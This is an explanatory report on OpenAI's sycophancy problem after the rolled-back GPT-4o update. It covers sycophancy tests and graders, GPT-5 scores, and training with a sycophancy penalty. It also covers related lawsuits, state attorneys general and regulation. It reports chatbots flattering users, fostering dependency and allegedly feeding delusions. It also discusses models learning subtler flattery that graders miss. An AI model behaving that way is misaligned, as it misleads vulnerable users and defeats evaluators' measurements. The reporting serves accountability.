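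OpenAI's promise most relevant to HH was to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' impressions or rough measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have blocked HH's release.

| Promise | Public record since |
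|---|---|
| Behaviour problems can block a launch | OpenAI has a minimum standard for sycophancy but has not published it |
| Sycophancy tests before release | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Better A/B tests | OpenAI measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5 |
| Volunteers try some models early ("alpha" testing) | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases" |
| More weight on hands-on checks | Outsiders can't observe this |
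| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Partly kept |

Outsiders can't easily check the first promise, because they can't tell a launch that OpenAI blocked from a model it never built. There is some evidence that OpenAI has a standard. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that the preset personalities offered with GPT-5 all "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy". So OpenAI did test each personality for flattery, at least that August. But it didn't publish the bar or the scores, and the bar may be low, since every personality cleared it.

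The promise about hands-on checks is just as hard to verify. To show that it now listens to its testers, OpenAI would have to describe another case in which their judgment conflicted with the metrics. Unlike users in an A/B test, alpha testers volunteer and know they are judging an unfinished model, so they might notice flattery that an ordinary user takes as a compliment. But OpenAI left itself free to decide when to use alpha testing.

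OpenAI has announced updates more openly than it did in April 2025. It told users in August that it was making GPT-5 warmer, and it admitted when GPT-5 launched that its default model did worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. But OpenAI has sometimes published the evidence late. It changed the default model again on 3 October 2025 to improve its answers to people in distress, and published the safety comparison with the previous version about three weeks later.

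### How a test for flattery works

To test a model for sycophancy, researchers give it prompts that might elicit flattery, such as a weak business plan or one side of a quarrel. A person or another language model then scores each answer against a written definition of sycophancy, and the researchers average the scores.

The choice of prompts and grader can change a sycophancy test's result. A model will look more sycophantic on prompts written as traps than on ordinary requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The grader has to judge whether the user deserved the praise. A grader that penalises all praise would reward a model for being cold, while one that looks only for gushing language would miss a calm answer that endorses a bad decision.

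OpenAI chose the prompts, ran the sycophancy test and graded the answers itself for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch. The prompts were a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and could draw out a bad response. OpenAI doesn't specify whether people or a language model graded the answers, but it probably used a language model, as it did for several other tests in the card.

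OpenAI checked its automatic grader for factual errors against human judges, who agreed with it 75% of the time. It reports no such check for sycophancy, where agreement is probably harder to reach because people can't look up whether a reply to someone's marital complaint was too kind, the way they can look up a date.

### GPT-5's scores

| Model | Score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in live traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
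|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

The fast model replaced GPT-4o as the one most people talked to, and its sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI's launch announcement said that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, which suggests that the grader marked each reply as sycophantic or not. But in the card, OpenAI describes a score for the "level" of sycophancy, so an average of 0.145 could also come from mild flattery across many answers. Either way, OpenAI had picked prompts likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4o flattered 14.5% of its users.

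The live figures reflect ordinary use more closely. During early A/B tests, OpenAI compared how common sycophancy was in a random sample of answers from the two models. It had not done this for HH. By measuring flattery as well as user preference, the company can see whether a more popular version is also more flattering.

OpenAI published only the relative falls, not the rates themselves. If 5% of GPT-4o's answers to free users had been sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about 1.6%, or 16 million in every billion answers. If the starting rate had been 1%, it would leave about 0.3%, or 3 million. OpenAI also called the live results preliminary.

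The comparison was with the GPT-4o of summer 2025, not HH, so it adds to the evidence that the model still flattered users a good deal after the rollback. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it also adjusted the restored model's system prompt.

The scores were also soon out of date. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer eight days after publishing them but gave no new figure to compare with 0.052. By early October, it had replaced that warmer version too.

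### Training a model on its test

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy. It also scored the model's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal, so that flattering answers became less likely. This is a more direct remedy for flattery than relying on a general reward for good answers.

In the earlier invented example of the weak business plan, giving approval a weight of 0.45 put the flattering answer ahead by 0.68 to 0.62. A 0.10 penalty for flattery would lower that answer's score to 0.58 and put the candid answer ahead again. OpenAI could therefore reduce flattery while still using its users' ratings. But the penalty works only on flattery the grader detects, and the approval reward still favours any it misses.

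*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that forcing sycophancy to be more subtle is "a large improvement" in the short term, since GPT-4o's version was impossible to overlook. But it objects that if training punishes only the flattery people notice, later models may learn the kind they don't, which is more dangerous because users can't discount it.

A grader with the same blind spot would also make the progress look greater than it was. If it detected 90% of GPT-4o's flattery but only half of GPT-5's, because GPT-5's was subtler, the true rates on OpenAI's prompts would be about 16% and 10%, a drop of 35% rather than 64%.

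Kirgis and colleagues' human graders found about three times as much bad behaviour in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, close to OpenAI's own ratio of 2.8. The close match is partly luck, because the two tests measured different things. But GPT-5 is unlikely to have merely learned to satisfy OpenAI's grader, since people who had no part in training it also found it much better behaved.

### Reliance, and a rival's figures

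A model can encourage someone to depend on it without flattering them. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and that the company was consulting clinicians and researchers about how to define it. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, introduced test conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported that the October model gave 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted in sensitive conversations.

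OpenAI took about half a year after the rollback to produce a public test of reliance, in which language models graded the answers. The test can show whether a reply encourages an unhealthy attachment, but OpenAI would have to follow people over time, as it did in its study with MIT, to find out whether users became less attached.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance from its chatbot, Claude. The share was 25% when they asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. These figures don't show whether Claude is more or less sycophantic than ChatGPT, because Anthropic assessed guidance conversations, while OpenAI scored answers to prompts it had selected, and each company used its own definition of sycophancy.

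The rates of flattery for each subject are more useful than the overall rate. In conversations about relationships, the chatbot usually gets only one side's account, and in those about spirituality, there may be no facts to check a belief against. A company that reported only an average could miss a serious problem in the conversations where people are most inclined to take the answer seriously. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5 are not broken down by subject.

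### What the written rules leave out

When HH came out, the Model Spec already required the model to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. It also barred the model from changing its account of the facts to suit the way a user phrased a question. HH broke these rules, so the fault lay in how OpenAI trained and tested the model.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it set out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

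Flattery is a hard case for an approach that starts from what users want. Someone who shares a first novel and asks for encouragement has given a clear instruction, but may also be about to spend their savings on printing it. The new values give a model good reasons to mention the savings, but they also leave more to its judgement, which comes largely from training. Less precise written rules therefore make the model's behaviour depend more on which answers OpenAI rewards.

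The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, but doesn't cover which data OpenAI may train on or how it should choose between two finished versions. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing", but not to drop the reward based on thumbs ratings, limit that reward's weight or stop considering usage. Its advertising principles rule out optimising for time spent and don't mention return rates.

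OpenAI was still training part of ChatGPT on users' preferences three months after the rollback. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router, which chooses the model that answers each message, is continuously trained on "preference rates for responses", users' decisions to switch models and measured correctness. The router can send more messages to whichever model people like better, though it can't make either model more flattering. The two GPT-5 models' sycophancy scores, 0.052 and 0.040, were too close for this to matter much, but it would matter more if one model flattered people far more often than the other.

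OpenAI could limit its use of approval data without ending it, for example by promising to compare return rates only among candidate models that had already passed a published sycophancy test.

### The California lawsuits

People who say that ChatGPT harmed them or killed a relative have asked courts to impose limits that OpenAI has not adopted. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs asked California's courts to manage eight such cases together. OpenAI supported the request, but two other plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. Raine's family had brought the August suit over their son's suicide.

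Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination after a hearing on 30 January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and other reports put the number of cases at 13, but the Superior Court of California's written *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists 12. The judge left out a case brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton because the court had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice of it, though they could raise it again later.

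The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependency. Their petition lists five features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They also say OpenAI released it without reasonable testing and failed to warn people. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the suits arise from GPT-4o. HH, the version OpenAI rolled back, was public for less than a week, so a plaintiff who talked to ChatGPT for months would have to show a fault in other versions too.

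These are mainly product liability claims, which don't require plaintiffs to prove that the manufacturer intended harm. A verdict against OpenAI therefore wouldn't necessarily establish its motives. A jury could decide that GPT-4o's design was unreasonably dangerous even if the company had misread its A/B tests in good faith.

The plaintiffs do have to prove that the product caused the injury, which may be harder. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. The lawyers who sought to have their cases coordinated expected OpenAI to use the same defences in all of them.

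Judge Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling but did not rule on their merits. He then paused them until a trial judge took over. Lawyers could not file new motions about evidence during the pause, but those who had already begun exchanging documents still had to discuss their disagreements. The plaintiffs expect to question OpenAI's staff under oath and examine terabytes of data, which could include the comparison of HH with the other finalists.

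### Rulings that are easy to misread

The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges in a federal lawsuit that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because a related case was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he thought the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. He also accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law", according to Courthouse News. His criticism concerned its lawyers' arguments about which court should hear the case, not whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

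In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within days Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The emergency order addressed a possible danger before any trial of the facts.

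OpenAI had already suspended the account. A company spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* said OpenAI had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to help. The quoted statement doesn't cover how the company weighed engagement when it released GPT-4o.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT encouraged an attack on other people, so a ruling might have little bearing on users who became dependent on the chatbot.

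New lawsuits repeat the accusation about engagement. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, his family says, had no history of mental illness. The complaint alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, a product "designed to maximize engagement", persuaded him that life was suffering. A more recent suit concerns a North Carolina woman who allegedly got ChatGPT's help planning to murder her husband. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, that suit also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. The number of such complaints shows how widely lawyers have adopted the theory, but the plaintiffs in each case still have to provide evidence for it.

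### The attorneys general

State officials began by writing letters to AI companies. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general signed one, and on 9 December many of them joined another to OpenAI and 12 other companies. The December signatories said that sycophantic and "delusional" outputs might break state laws on defective products, unfair practices and children's privacy, and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 changes.

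In the letter, the attorneys general blamed flattery on training that gives too much influence to human feedback, such as thumbs ratings. They cited OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 and the study by Sharma and colleagues. Because their account of what went wrong at OpenAI comes from the company itself, the letter does not independently confirm it.

Several of their requests go further than anything OpenAI had promised. They asked companies to:

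- "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety";
- judge executives and staff partly on safety, and not just on growth or revenue;
- publish the results of sycophancy tests before each release;
- submit models to independent audits;
- notify users who may have received harmful sycophantic answers.

Test results for the October 2025 update came out after people had been using the model for weeks, so publishing them before release would have mattered. OpenAI ran and graded the GPT-5 tests itself, a weakness that outside audits would address.

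A company could comply with the attorneys general's request to separate revenue from safety and still release the version that brought more people back. Daily return isn't revenue, and in spring 2025 OpenAI treated HH's flattery as a question of style rather than safety. To prevent such a release, the attorneys general would have had to ask for limits on usage measures too.

They also wanted companies to train everyone who supplies human feedback to recognise sycophancy. A company can train its paid annotators, but not the hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users whose clicks OpenAI blamed in April. Taken literally, the request would all but require OpenAI to stop using those clicks as a reward.

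By the following summer, the states had moved on to subpoenas and lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company had promoted ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In the complaint, the state's attorney general calls the company's practices a public nuisance and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

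Eight more states followed in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states cite the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it didn't fulfil. Sycophancy is only part of their evidence, so they could win on the safety claims without proving why GPT-4o flattered people.

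Including Florida's, there are now nine state cases in nine different courts, which may rule differently. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, but that suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, concerns experimental AI agents that attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Federal regulators and new laws

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a CBS News report of October 2026. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean the agency has accused either company of breaking the law. A request about safeguards could cover the tests OpenAI ran before releasing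 a model, but the reported subjects don't include user retention. The states explicitly asked about retention in their June 2026 subpoena.

Some laws that weren't written for chatbots might still apply to their flattery. The attorneys general cite a Maryland law that bars companies from encouraging children to act against their own interests and requires them to assess the effects of their online products. They also cite Vermont's design code, which imposes a duty of care towards children. Neither law would help an adult harmed by a chatbot's flattery.

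California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The break reminder may shorten long sessions, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing its next model by how many users return the next day.
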